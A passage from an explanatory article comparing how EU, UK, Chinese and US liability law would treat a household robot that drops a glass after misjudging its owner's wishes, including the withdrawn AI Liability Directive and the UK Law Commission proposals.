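The new Directive covers defective products. To sue a care agency that lent her the robot and never checked it, the woman generally has to prove fault under national law. The AI Liability Directive would have helped with such claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

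The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, officially withdrew it in October 2025. That December, the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

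Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba, who called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the proposal but national governments had been reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the new product rules cover certain aspects of liability.

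Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, had made the best reply to Kokalari a few days earlier. He told Jahangir, in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), that fines under the Act punish a company but don't compensate the person it has harmed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, made a less helpful comparison. She pointed out that we hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and asked why AI companies should be treated differently. The new Directive now puts a household robot's software under the same rules as the charger.

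Reviving the old proposal would therefore add little to the woman's claim against the manufacturer, but it could make a claim against the care agency easier. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* reports that a study for the Parliament found both directives insufficient and called for a separate strict liability regime. If that regime covered the agency and the robot counted as high-risk, she would not have to prove that the agency had been careless.

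### What may change in the United Kingdom

British consumers have had strict product liability since the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The woman could use it today because her robot is a physical object, but she would have to prove the defect and the causal link without the new European presumptions. The Law Commission's *Product liability* notes that reported cases are few and suggest claimants may struggle to prove either point when the technology is complex. It's also uncertain what courts should consider when deciding how much safety people may expect.

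The Commission, which advises on law reform, published provisional proposals on 8 October 2026. Products would include software and AI systems, even those supplied only by download. Online marketplaces and fulfilment companies could be liable as well as producers. Courts would have a clearer framework for judging defects, and where there are exceptional evidential difficulties, they could use a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism".

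"Exceptional" may be a hard standard to meet. If most claims about learning robots involve a program that users can't inspect, a court might regard the difficulty as normal for such products and refuse to apply the presumption. The Commission would also keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. The most important update for the woman would determine whether a producer could still argue that a defect learned after sale did not exist at the time of supply.

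None of this is law yet. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year.

### A restaurant robot in Chaozhou

Chinese courts have already divided the cost of an injury caused by a service robot. When a restaurant's delivery robot hit a child in Chaozhou, Guangdong province, the court made the restaurant bear half the loss.

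The ruling put part of the loss on the business that was using the robot. China's Civil Code gives people who run business premises a duty to keep them safe, separately from a producer's liability for defects. A care home that used the cup robot might have to pay under this duty, but the woman at home has no such business to sue. She could instead claim from the producer or the seller under product liability. The producer could defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation, or that scientific knowledge at the time was not enough to detect it. The Code also requires producers who discover a defect later to warn people or recall the product, so reports from other homes of the robot letting go too early would matter.

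The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in September 2026 that bears on such disputes. Opinions of this kind guide judges but can't amend the Code.

Neither the Chaozhou accident nor the other reported robot injuries involved inferred preferences. They show how courts may divide a loss among the people around a robot, but no court has yet had to decide whether a mistaken inference about what someone wants is a defect.

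### Design defects in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. It distinguishes a manufacturing defect, where an item departs from its design, from a design defect. The woman's robot followed its design, so she would have to argue that the design was defective.

In many states, courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. This is still called strict liability, but it is much like negligence because the court judges whether the manufacturer should have designed the robot differently. Courts in other states ask what an ordinary consumer would expect, and some use both tests. In California, a claimant can show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

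For the dropped glass, the simple alternative is to keep the gripper closed until the sensors detect that the weight is gone. This costs little and doesn't require anyone to understand what the robot has learned. If the mistake came from within a general model and no such limit could have prevented it, the claimant's experts might have to propose different training data or a different network and show that it would have behaved better, which could cost more than her claim is worth.

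A 2026 proposal by the legal scholar Duffourc concentrates on product behaviour. This is a promising place to start for a learning robot, since the woman can describe what it did even if nobody can explain which part of the program was responsible. A court would still need a standard for judging that behaviour. It's easy to defend a rule that a robot should not release a glass nobody is holding, but harder to say when a robot should have asked before acting on a guess about what someone likes.

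### How the regimes compare

The table assumes that the woman owns the robot and is suing over the dropped glass.

| Regime | Who pays | What she must prove | Does unforeseeability excuse the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British negligence | Whoever was careless | Carelessness, injury and causal link | Yes, if this kind of harm was unforeseeable |
| EU, new Directive | Manufacturer, or the importer and certain others if it is outside the EU | Defect, injury and causal link, with presumptions to help | Only if the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed the defect, and her state allows the defence |
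| UK, 1987 Act | Producer, and in some cases the importer or supplier | Defect, injury and causal link | Only if producers could not have been expected to discover the defect |
| UK, proposals | The same, plus online marketplaces and others | The same, with a presumption in exceptional cases | The existing defence stays, with updates |
| China | Producer or seller | Defect, injury and causal link | Only if science could not have revealed the defect when the product went into circulation |
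| US, design defect | Manufacturer, and in many states the seller | In many states, a safer alternative design | Often, because the test covers foreseeable risks |

She has a good chance of winning under all of these rules, because the danger was easy to foresee and cheap to prevent. The differences matter more when a manufacturer has fitted sensible limits and a general model still produces a harmful action within them. A negligence claim would probably fail, since the company took reasonable care. In many American states, the claim would also fail unless her experts could describe a safer design. Under the new European rules, a court could presume the defect from the circumstances, and the company would have to pay unless it rebutted the presumption or proved a defence.
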